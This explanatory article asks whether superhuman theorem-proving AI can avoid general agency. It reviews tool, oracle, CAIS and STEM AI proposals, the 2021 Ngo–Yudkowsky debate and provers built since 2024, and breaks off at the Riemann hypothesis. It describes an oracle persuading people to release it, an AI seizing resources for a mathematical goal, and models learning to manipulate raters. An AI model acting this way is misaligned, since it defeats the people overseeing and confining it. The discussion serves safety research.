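# Can AI prove theorems at a superhuman level without becoming a dangerous general agent?

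## Machine-checked proof and earlier proposals for capable AI without agency

Automated theorem proving is the use of computers to find mathematical proofs. Programs have done this since the 1950s, but for most of that time only in narrow areas of mathematics. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which makes an older question in AI safety more important in practice: can an AI become far better than any human at proving theorems without also becoming a system that plans and acts in the wider world, beyond its makers' control? Some researchers think mathematics is about the safest work to give a very capable AI. Others suspect that proving hard theorems takes the same abilities as running a company or deceiving a supervisor, so that nobody could build an AI that does the first without making it largely capable of the rest.

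The question took its present form in September 2021, in a conversation between the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Researchers had already made four proposals, between 2012 and 2020, for getting the benefits of capable AI without the agency. Theorem proving is a good case for testing all four because of how computers check proofs.

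### Formal proof and the search for it

A proof in a mathematics journal is an argument for experts, who fill in the small gaps themselves. A formal proof has no gaps and is written in a language so exact that a program called a proof checker can check every step. The best-known checker is the core of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. It applies a fixed set of logical rules and rejects any proof containing a step that does not follow, whether the proof came from a professor or an untrusted AI. People still have to trust the checker and read the theorem's statement to see whether it expresses what they meant.

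A theorem prover, in the current sense, is an AI system that searches for proofs of given statements. A very small theorem is enough to show the search at work. Lean defines addition on the counting numbers by two rules: n + 0 = n, and n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1. The statement n + 0 = n therefore holds by definition. The statement 0 + n = n looks just as obvious, but neither rule delivers it for every n at once, because the zero stands on the wrong side. It needs induction: show that the statement holds for 0, then show that if it holds for some number k it also holds for k + 1. In Lean the whole proof reads:

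```
theorem zero_add (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

A prover builds this proof one step at a time. It starts with the goal 0 + n = n and picks the step "induction on n". Lean returns two subgoals. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, which follows from the first rule (`rfl` tells Lean that both sides are the same by definition). The second is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, and here the prover may assume 0 + k = k. The second rule turns the left side into (0 + k) + 1, so adding one to both sides of the assumption completes the proof. If the prover had picked a bad step, Lean would have returned an error or a new goal no easier than the old one.

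Real theorems take many more steps, and the possibilities multiply. With 30 candidate steps at each of 20 stages, there are 30 to the power of 20 sequences, or about 3.5 × 10^29. A computer trying a billion per second would need roughly eleven trillion years, some 800 times the age of the universe. The search therefore needs direction, which in modern provers comes from a neural network trained on earlier proofs and failures to rank the steps worth trying. If the network could cut the 30 candidates to the right two at every stage, about a million sequences would remain, which a computer could easily try in an afternoon. This network accounts for nearly all of a prover's ability and contains nearly everything its designers cannot interpret.

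### Proof search, agency and the Riemann hypothesis

In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky described what intelligent systems have in common as a search for an input x that makes S(R(x)) high, where R maps the input to a result and S scores that result. The search is consequentialist when x is an action or a plan, R predicts what would happen, and S scores the predicted result.

A theorem prover fits the same formula. Here x is a sequence of proof steps, R runs the checker on it, and S is 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. R is then an exact calculation inside a computer. For a system that acts in the world, R has to forecast the world, including people who may help or interfere, and S ranks states of that world. Only this kind of forecast has to include the possibility that the system is switched off. It is less clear how much the two searches share in practice.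 Both must break a large goal into smaller ones, recognize dead ends and put effort where it is most likely to help, and a network that learned to do this very well for proofs might have learned skills that also work outside mathematics.

General agency is the ability and tendency to pursue goals in the world across many domains and over long periods. A system could search for proofs better than any human without having any general agency, provided no part of it predicts or ranks states of the world.

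The 2021 conversation also gives a standard for usefulness, the pivotal act, which is Yudkowsky's name for an action that stops anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. He expected that, in the best case, only a few actors would have human-level general AI for three months to two years, after which too many would have it. Someone would have to use the technology to prevent the disaster within that time. His usual example, which he says is not the actual plan, is to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs. A prover can be perfectly safe and still fail this standard because it leaves the world in as much danger as before.

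The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic illustration of how an AI with a purely mathematical goal could be dangerous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Engineers ask an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, recalls an earlier version of the idea. Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess could justify converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom argued more generally that acquiring resources, staying in existence and becoming more intelligent help with almost any final goal, so very different agents would all pursue them.

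The story depends on the system choosing among actions in the solar system and ranking them by whether they settle a purely mathematical question. A system that can choose only among proof steps could not make such a move. The thought experiment does not show which of these two systems a developer would get by training hard on mathematics. All four proposals below are attempts to ensure that the result is the harmless one.

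### Tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized Yudkowsky's organization, the Singularity Institute, in a review for neglecting an obvious option, AI that recommends actions but doesn't take them. His example was Google Maps, which is much better than people at planning routes, yet people don't fear it. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it.

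Karnofsky described the difference as one between two instruction sets. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given fixed data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool reports A to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software permits this. The attraction is that such a program has no motive to mislead, because neither of its two steps instructs it to bring anything about. It can still misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but its mistakes should not be slanted toward getting a human to do something.

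Yudkowsky replied the same year, objecting to the reporting step, which looks harmless. "Summarize the result in a user-friendly way" is easy to write in English, but to write it in code, a programmer has to make the machine model the user, predict what the user would believe after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. The machine is then already searching over effects on a human being. Checking the answers is also difficult. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, people cannot confirm by inspection that the protein will fold as predicted. They must either trust the answer or demand answers that they find convincing, and in the second case the machine is selecting for what convinces them.

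In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued instead that tools would lose to agents, because customers want results and will pay for the system that delivers them without waiting for a person. If human review takes half the time of a trading decision, better software can at most double the speed. By about 2007, humans contributed so little to human-computer chess teams that wins increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes. Branwen added that agents would also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and thinking time will learn faster than one that cannot. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

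The economic half of this argument is strong wherever a human reviewer is the bottleneck. The half about intelligence uses "agency" very broadly. Branwen counts a network's choice of which part of its input to attend to, or which examples to learn from, as an action. A theorem prover can make all of those choices, and decide which lemma to attempt and when to give up, without acting on anything outside a closed computer. So the argument supports the view that good provers will search and direct their own learning. It gives much weaker support to the view that they will be general agents, though Branwen warns that a planner intelligent enough to plan its own planning might discover dangerous strategies along the way.

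### Oracle AI

An oracle AI may well have goals, so its designers rely on confinement rather than on its having no goals. The system has no network connection or robot arms, and it affects the outside world only by answering questions. This approach is appealing because engineers understand physical and digital confinement far better than they understand machine motives, and because people can watch a single output channel. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

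An oracle that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, considered a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would trick or persuade people into letting it out. Under those assumptions, the oracle gives that answer even if it has no other way out of its box. They then proposed two designs meant to be safe even in this case.

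The low-bandwidth oracle picks from a short list of answers that people have judged harmless, in the extreme case only yes or no. Its reward must depend on the current question alone, or it might spread a harmful message over many individually harmless answers. For the same reason, it is risky to ask one oracle for the first five bits of an answer and another for the last five before anyone has verified the first five.

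The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads them. Before anyone sees an answer, a random process occasionally triggers an "erasure" (E), which permanently hides the answer from people. An automatic system later scores the hidden answer, o, against the actual value of the quantity in question, F. The reward is S(F, o) if E happens and zero if it does not, where S is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected reward for an honest estimate. The oracle's best policy is therefore to report the expected value of F given E, which is its estimate of F if nobody ever sees the answer. Manipulating a reader earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there is a reader.

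This safety makes public predictions less accurate, as Armstrong and O'Rourke showed with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a prediction, it partly fulfilled itself. For example, a company that would have earned 6, and for which the oracle predicted 6, went on to earn 7.8. The network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. The error persisted in the public cases because the network was predicting what companies would earn if nobody saw its predictions.

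Mathematical questions mostly avoid this drawback. Whether a theorem is true does not depend on who has read the answer, and a proof checker can already serve as the automatic judge that the design requires, without waiting for events. A long formal proof could carry a lot of information besides the mathematics, but a cautious operator could run the checker in a sealed room and release only one bit, whether it accepted the proof.

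### Comprehensive AI Services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed that AI could become fully general as a collection of services, with no single agent in charge. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. Each service has a bounded task, such as translating a text, and human-guided development systems, themselves collections of services, produce and upgrade the rest. Drexler argued that enough of these services, including the service of creating new ones, could together do anything a general AI could do. He based this model on the growing collection of services that companies were actually building, and thought writers on AI risk were wrong to start from one superintelligent mind that must be confined or made benevolent.

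The argument for its safety starts from Bostrom's own premises. If any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, it can serve a small one. Acquiring resources and resisting shutdown are useful for goals that reach far into the future. They don't help a system translate a single sentence, and since its developers reward quality and low cost, training should remove computation spent on anything else. The system may need wide knowledge of history or chemistry to translate well, but that knowledge does not by itself make it a strategist. Drexler lists systems that prove theorems among the intelligent systems that are not agents in any relevant sense.

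For proofs, the weak point is duration. Translating a sentence ends when the whole sentence has been translated, but the search for a proof of a hard conjecture has no natural end, and more hardware always helps. "Prove this, or report failure after ten thousand processor-hours" is a bounded task, unlike "Prove this", which is the instruction in Bostrom's story. So people have to supply the bound, and the training has to make the system respect it.

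Ngo answered Drexler in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), two years before the conversation with Yudkowsky. Ngo granted that specialized services might well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs before any single superhuman general AI existed, but doubted that the arrangement would last, because many hard tasks do not split into parts that a human could specify. Systems that learn a task from end to end already beat systems assembled from hand-designed pieces. People also use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so one system with those faculties would probably be more efficient than many that duplicate them. Finally, someone must combine the services for each new task. An AI overseer that did this would need broad knowledge of the world and long-range plans, which would make it a general agent.

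Drexler had already conceded much of this, writing that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people would probably build general agents unless something actively prevented them. He and Ngo differ in their forecasts of whether specialized or general systems will be more efficient. If Ngo is right, a standalone theorem prover would be possible and harmless, but the strongest prover at any time would still tend to be a general system that also does mathematics.

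### STEM AI

The last of the four proposals restricts what the system learns. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares proposals by whether the training objective is a good one, whether the trained system really adopts it, and whether the method is competitive on cost and performance. Proposal six, STEM AI, is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to use tools that inspect the model's internal workings to make sure it is not reasoning about anything else. A system that knows nothing about people could hardly deceive them, because it would not know that it has overseers or what they want to hear.

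Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) set out the case against building AI systems that model humans in a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*. They argued, among other things, that if a system is trained to produce what people approve of, testing it for human approval adds little, because training has already optimized it to pass that test. If the system has no model of people, human judgment remains an independent check.

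They also acknowledged difficulties. Much of what people want from AI concerns people, so a system without any model of them would be less useful. A system can also learn to model humans without anyone noticing, since almost any data that people produce carries traces of them. This is true even of formal mathematics. Lean's mathematical library contains English comments and names that its contributors chose, and the selection of theorems reflects what humans find interesting. A determined developer could strip out the comments and rename everything, but it is unclear whether the resulting prover could compete with one that had also been trained on the world's textbooks, and commercial pressure favors including them.

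### Why theorem proving is the cleanest test

The main objections to these proposals all apply to most uses of AI. A business plan or a drug design is hard to check, works by changing the world, and can't be judged without knowledge of people. Proof is unusual because a machine can check the output completely and the task involves nothing in the world. The tool's user doesn't need to be persuaded of anything, since the checker accepts or rejects the proof. The oracle's operator can discard everything in the answer except the verdict. A service that proves theorems under a fixed budget is tightly bounded, and it needs less information about human beings than any other serious intellectual work does.

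If a very strong prover trained under such conditions still became a general agent, the same four ideas would be unlikely to work in medicine or engineering. Success in mathematics would carry over less easily, because those fields have no proof checker. Even in mathematics, the checker examines only the finished proof, not what else the network that found it has learned to do.

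## The 2021 dispute over whether strong provers become agents

In an online chat on 5 September 2021, Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI might make the world safer by doing alignment research, and that a system built to solve intellectual problems could become more intelligent than people while staying much less agentic. Yudkowsky doubted both claims. Ngo then tried an easier case, asking whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone.

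Yudkowsky was describing what capable AIs would be like by default, and did not say that a strong prover has to become an agent. He repeatedly objected when Ngo summarized his views as claims about what a capable AI "will need" to be like. He said that a pivotal act made only of theorem proving, with no need to explain the proofs to people, would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue". He did not know how to build such a prover without killing everybody, but he added that his model ruled out very little. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5, but he worried about what they will build first with the methods they have.

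Ngo described an AI that learns to prove whatever theorems it receives, perhaps by training against a second system that sets the problems. He thought it could get far beyond human level without having any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that this estimate was predictably biased. He argued that people prove theorems by reusing reasoning that evolved for chipping stone handaxes and dealing with other people, and that anyone who knew how they do this would find it more plausible that an AI's skill at theorems could extend to making handaxes and manipulating humans.

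Yudkowsky then described a prover that he thought might be safe. In his example, aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and their sum. People could then try to build a "shallow mind" that learns an enormous number of shallow proof patterns by playing against itself. It would never grasp mathematics as abstractly as people do, but its memory and depth of search would make up for that. He wasn't sure this would work, but he thought it was possible. Ngo said he meant something stronger, a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do and perhaps understands nothing else.

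Ngo later accepted the point about bias but saw an opposite bias too, since people who don't know the mechanisms behind different abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any creature able to see could also hear.

Yudkowsky soon went beyond the idea of a shallow mind and suggested that a mathematical AI could combine an uninterpretable pattern recognizer with an outer program that directs the search, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go. The outer program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. He therefore thought it plausible that a non-agentic superhuman prover of formal theorems would be much easier to build, though he allowed that this might turn out to be false. He still expected that the obvious successors of current methods, once superhuman enough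 at almost any task, would generalize to taking over the world. With theorem proving, this would plausibly happen more slowly and at a higher level of skill, especially if developers kept the search separate from the network. How much longer it would take is an empirical question.

### Why agency might come by default

In the published log, Yudkowsky asks that nobody call any of these replies his "main" argument, because he chooses his points to fit what the other person doubts. His reasons for expecting agency by default were responses to Ngo's doubts, and he might have given someone else different ones.

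One argument was that human mathematics is full of goals. People want to prove a lemma because it would help with a theorem. This alone establishes little about a machine, since a subgoal in a formal proof is only another statement to prove. It matters more if the network learns a general way to handle subgoals that would also work on other problems.

Yudkowsky argued on 8 September that training tends to find a single set of overlapping patterns that handles the many subproblems in hard problems, because such a set is easier to come across than a separate trick for each. He cited human evolution as evidence. Natural selection rewarded chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains later built nuclear power plants, although selection had never rewarded building them. When he and Ngo returned to the subject in their next conversation, Yudkowsky said that human goal pursuit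 carried over to new environments because the pattern behind it is simple, even though the brain is large.

Ngo distrusted the abstraction because, he said, powerful ideas get messier when applied to the real world and usually become less predictive. He pointed to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had emphasized AI that improves its own design, but much of the progress since then had come from more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had been right about its own subject but that other things had happened first, and he granted that he could plausibly be wrong elsewhere in the same way. Mathematics could be such a case. General problem-solving patterns might be as powerful as he thinks, but strong provers could still arrive first by a route that hardly uses them.

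His best-known illustration was that it is hard to build a system that drives red cars very well but is far from being able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have almost everything in common. Even a system that had never driven a blue car would only need something to direct its existing skill at one.

The analogy explains the claim well but gives no evidence for it, because Ngo was asking whether the difference between proving a theorem and running a company matters as little as paint does to steering. Yudkowsky did offer some evidence from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which learned many skills from one kind of training when Hanson had expected separate training for each. Ngo drew the opposite lesson from the same model, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks but was hardly agentic. Both readings fit GPT-3, whose skills spread from one kind of text to another but did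 not turn into the long pursuit of a goal.

Yudkowsky's claim is about how close the abilities are to each other, so a prover that behaves harmlessly does not refute it. A better test would be to measure whether a narrow prover learns planning tasks outside mathematics faster than an untrained network of the same size. If the prover had a head start that grew as it got better at mathematics, that would support Yudkowsky's view. The idea of shared patterns would be seriously weakened if even very strong provers had no head start. Yudkowsky accepted that a system can be tested for shallowness by giving it problems slightly unlike its training examples and seeing whether it fails.

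### The planner for imaginary situations

Ngo tried to separate reasoning about consequences from wanting them. His example was a system that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan for reaching the goal. If the situation is hypothetical, the system still has to reason about consequences, but Ngo thought it differed from an agent that is trying to achieve something in its actual situation.

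Yudkowsky accepted that such a system makes sense and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Training might fail to produce it, because a network that practices on imaginary situations need not end up with goals limited to those situations. A plan that would harm its imaginary operators might also harm the real ones who read it. And anyone could type in a description of the real world, and the same planner would then make plans for the real world without any internal change. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who moderated, noted that this planner still differs in that it describes plans and does not execute them. Yudkowsky answered that one more line of code would remove that difference.

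The switch is much harder for a theorem prover because its input is a formal statement. The user would have to describe the real world in that statement, including the people in it and how they would respond, and nobody knows how to do that accurately. Exact models do exist for smaller things, such as chess games and computer programs. "There is a sequence of moves that wins from this chess position" is a theorem, and a proof that constructs the sequence is a plan. The same is true of "there is an input that makes this program reveal the password". A strong prover is therefore already a planner wherever someone can supply an exact model, and the danger in those cases comes mostly from the person who chooses the statement. If superhuman provers were poor at planning problems written as theorems, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's view that the structure of planning is what matters.

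### Why science is riskier than proof

Ngo had started with theorems because they were the clearer case, but he wanted AI that solves scientific problems. Yudkowsky saw a wide gap between proving theorems and doing science, for three reasons. First, people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a proof. Second, science requires hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model that world. Third, science often needs experiments. To design one, the AI must search for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish between two hypotheses, which is already planning in the real world.

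He described a middle case, an AI that studies only data it did not help produce, such as particle collider records. He called this "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He also warned that the ability to do mathematics may be inseparable from the ability to do science, because scientists infer hidden causes from what they observe and humans do something similar in mathematics.

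Ngo saw world-modeling as a spectrum, from physics equations barely distinguishable from mathematics to humans controlling their bodies. A file of collider results seemed to him very different from the sights and sounds a body receives. He also thought a network was unlikely to come to model itself without strong pressure from training. Yudkowsky replied that science might not require a self-model, but that training might still produce one if it were even slightly useful.

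These three reasons apply only to a narrow prover. A general-purpose model trained on human writing and on people's ratings of its answers already has a model of the world and practice at pleasing judges before it attempts any proof. Asking it for formal proofs makes those outputs checkable but changes nothing else about the model.

### Ngo on what training rewards

Ngo argued that humans are ambitious because they evolved in bodies that had to survive and in societies that rewarded power, while evolution did very little to optimize their brains for science. An AI trained on theorems is optimized to prove them, not to survive or gain power, so he thought it should be considerably easier to reach Einstein's level at science than the same level at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought that people who don't see what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how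 far they can push an AI's scientific ability without also making it capable of taking over the world.

Ngo added an argument from the genomic bottleneck, the small amount of information that genes can carry. Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander later put rough numbers on it in a conversation. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs with four possible values each, or about 750 megabytes. If 90% of it is junk and a tenth of the remainder wires the brain, then about 7.5 megabytes specify a brain with 100 trillion connections. That is too little for parents to pass on what they know through their genes, so each child has to learn it again, which favors general learners who can cope with whatever they meet. A neural network, by contrast, keeps its connections from one training step to the next, so it can accumulate what works.

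Yudkowsky called this an "indisputable" reason why humans are more agentic than they would otherwise have been, and he advised against imposing anything like it on a prover. So the human case is weaker evidence about provers than it first seems. But this doesn't show that provers are safe, because the argument depends on the assumption that accumulated patterns are enough for a network. A network can't memorize the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved yet, and general methods should become more useful as the theorems get harder.

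Ngo also argued that agency comes in degrees. He imagined an AI that has learned to run experiments lasting hours or days, but loses track of what it is doing when left running for a month because its training never required a long memory. Yudkowsky counted limits of this kind among the obvious precautions, but he recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then worked on about 4,000. A finished system may therefore exceed the limits of its training, and a prover that has only worked under a fixed budget could do the same.

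If agency comes in degrees, much useful work might lie below the dangerous level. Yudkowsky granted that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics until it had the general intelligence of a "village idiot" would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about the level of Einstein. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo objected that if narrow AI could do better science than the village idiot but never match Einstein, its ceiling would have to fall in the small gap between two members of one species. Yudkowsky said he suspected the ceiling was below the village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

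Yudkowsky's view is also hard to test. He thought that a language model could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor, using arguments it had found online, and still be unable to do science. New proofs are a better test, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model cannot have read a proof that did not exist. But a success would settle the dispute only if the system was narrow. If a general-purpose model produced the proof, Yudkowsky could reply that it had used general intelligence to do so.

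*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) argued that a search for plans to cure cancer would mostly turn up dangerous ones. Ngo put the problem most sharply in a comment on the post, where he replaced "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster through solving the Riemann hypothesis, still open at the time, to taking over the galaxy. The argument plainly fails for chess. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. Since the argument has the same form for every task, something other than its form has to show which tasks it holds for.

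The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied, much as Minsky had, that a powerful general AI told to be the best at chess might acquire resources and eliminate its opponents. Ngo agreed, but said that such an AI would misbehave on almost any task. He was asking how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. Humans took over the world without being able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but an AI might be able to prove it before it could take over the world. Another commenter suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the world, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would be hard but safe. Ngo asked why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should not fall at tasks half as hard, or ten times as hard, and the commenter conceded that nobody knew.

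### Shah on where the reasoning is aimed

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, joined the argument in November 2021 with a draft summary of the debate for his newsletter. The discussion that followed is in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Shah accepted more of Yudkowsky's case than Ngo had. He agreed that plans with a large effect on the world need consequentialist reasoning, that such reasoning is a major source of danger, and that people will build AI capable of it.

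He was more hopeful for other reasons. He thought that limiting AI systems would not solve the problem but would raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. For example, a system that only states plans could not cause extinction until its plans were complicated enough to fool the people carrying them out. He thought there was a "non-trivially probable" chance that such measures would keep working until AI could perform a pivotal act. He gave similar odds that the AI's reasoning would be aimed at a good enough goal without much effort, and he expected some cooperation to avoid the riskiest projects. He claimed only that disaster was not overwhelmingly likely, not that any of this was safe.

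Shah also expected the rules of thumb inside AI systems to deepen gradually until they amounted to consequentialist planning, whereas he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, each generation of provers should be slightly better than the last at tasks outside mathematics, giving researchers time to respond, and a sudden jump would be evidence against his view.

On 13 November they discussed a model trained only to predict text. Yudkowsky said it must contain something that multiplies in order to predict writing about multiplication, and something that does science in order to predict new science. Human scientists set themselves the goal of explaining the data, try out hypotheses, repair those that fail, and invent tools such as calculus. Shah agreed that a sufficiently capable model would do something similar internally, and he had never thought that training on prediction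 made a model safe.

But he pointed out that people who reason this way don't usually try to take over the world for the sake of better science. Explaining the data is a subgoal that serves their other purposes. The danger must therefore depend on the final goal. He had asked why a system's goal would be bad and kept hearing what a system with a bad goal would do, which he called circular. The same point applies to proofs. A network that finds long proofs very likely contains a goal-directed search, and the goal of that search may simply be to finish the proof.

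In a fuller answer, Yudkowsky later argued that a system optimized for one target comes to pursue things that merely coincided with that target during training. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving offspring, and they went on to build Moon rockets. He also argued that people can only show an AI their own ratings, which contain systematic errors, rather than what they really want. An AI that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn that manipulating the raters works.

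The problem with ratings nearly disappears for a narrow prover, because the checker's verdict is the real target and the prover can exploit only bugs in the checker or a badly stated theorem. The problem of stray goals remains, since a prover could acquire drives that only happened to coincide with finding proofs. It is harder to see how those drives would come to concern the outside world, which the prover never encountered in training, whereas early humans already lived in the world their descendants transformed. A general-purpose model that does mathematics has no such protection, and both parts of Yudkowsky's answer apply to it.

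Shah suspected that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether to trust arguments about the mechanisms inside a system or arguments about what its training selects for. Yudkowsky held that any consistent account of the mechanisms turns out less hopeful than a list of the properties people would like. In 2021 nobody could look inside a large network well enough to settle the question. They did make differing forecasts on one question that events could test. Yudkowsky expected that large language models trained on online text, without major additions, would fail to learn engineering reasoning at the level of a smart human before the world ended. Shah thought they would learn it eventually, though probably too slowly to compete with other designs.

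That November, Ngo wrote that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way toward Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate. Ngo did not find Yudkowsky's intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but he thought they were not compelling enough to support all the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from them.

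## What the theorem provers built since 2024 show

When Ngo and Yudkowsky argued in September 2021, no theorem prover was strong enough to test either one's claims. Google DeepMind built the first serious candidates in 2024, and they looked much like the narrow systems the two had imagined.

### The narrow route: AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, combines a deduction engine with a language model. The engine uses fixed geometric rules to work out everything that follows from a diagram. If that doesn't prove the result, the language model suggests adding something to the diagram. For example, suppose a triangle has AB = AC, and the engine can't prove from the triangle alone that the angles at B and C are equal. If the model adds D, the midpoint of BC, then triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the angles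 are equal. Harder problems take several such rounds. DeepMind trained the language model on about 100 million examples that a program generated from random diagrams, without using any human proofs.

AlphaProof works in Lean and covers much more of mathematics. DeepMind described it in *Nature* in November 2025. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of computer code and mathematical text, then on some 300,000 human-written Lean proof steps. The next stage was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, Lean checked each attempt, and the network learned from the successes which steps to prefer. A bad translation did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practice on the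 resulting formal statement.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained while attempting them. A language model wrote huge numbers of variants of each problem, such as special cases and simpler versions, and AlphaProof trained on those until it could prove the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The four included the hardest problem in the contest, which only five students solved. The conditions were generous, since people translated the problems into Lean by hand and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

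AlphaProof is close to the design Yudkowsky had called plausible, an uninterpretable pattern recognizer inside a search program like AlphaZero's. It only chooses proof steps in Lean, so proving theorems at Olympiad level evidently does not require general agency. But Olympiad level is far from superhuman, and AlphaProof needed a general-purpose model to write most of its training problems.

### General-purpose models take the lead

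A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind entered general-purpose language models instead. Both models read the 2025 Olympiad problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Vatter's *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* puts them in a tie for 27th place with 46 students. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems, so its result did not come purely from general training.

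Specialist companies have also done well. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, solved five of the same six problems in Lean. AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, solved 8 of 12 problems during the 2025 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, according to Lean's website. But a system that writes Lean isn't necessarily narrow. Aristotle combines a search for formal proofs with a component that first reasons in ordinary language and proposes lemmas. A company can also start from a general-purpose model and train it further on proofs. Unless the starting model is known to have learned only mathematics, the resulting prover's success is weak evidence about narrow provers.

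In 2026 the general-purpose models moved from contests to research. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in May, in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, that many of the advances came from such models without special mathematical training, though the models still mostly reused known techniques. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a public OpenAI model, proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture, which states that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the model was prompted to work for at least eight hours before giving up and returned a proof after one. In October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models produce a decent research result within an hour, with little or no human help.

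The mathematician Timothy Gowers runs a group at Cambridge that tried to build provers by working out how people find proofs. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) concedes that language models now prove interesting theorems without that understanding, so the group no longer has one of its main motives.

These results don't come from a controlled comparison of general and specialized systems. Tao (2026) explains in *Math 2.0* that AI companies put mathematics ahead of other uses because proofs can be checked objectively and need no physical experiments, and because mathematics has a large digital literature. General-purpose models have therefore had enormous investment, and a purely mathematical system with as much computing power might do much better than AlphaProof. Ngo's 2019 forecast that general systems would beat specialized ones looks right so far, but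 partly because companies expected the same and invested in general systems.

The leading models also work as agents. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. These models had also trained on human writing, software and long tasks with tools, and any of these is more likely than theorem proving to have made them agents.

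### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... for numbers s above 1 and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every s at which the function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part exactly 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to X never differs from the standard estimate by much more than the square root of X.

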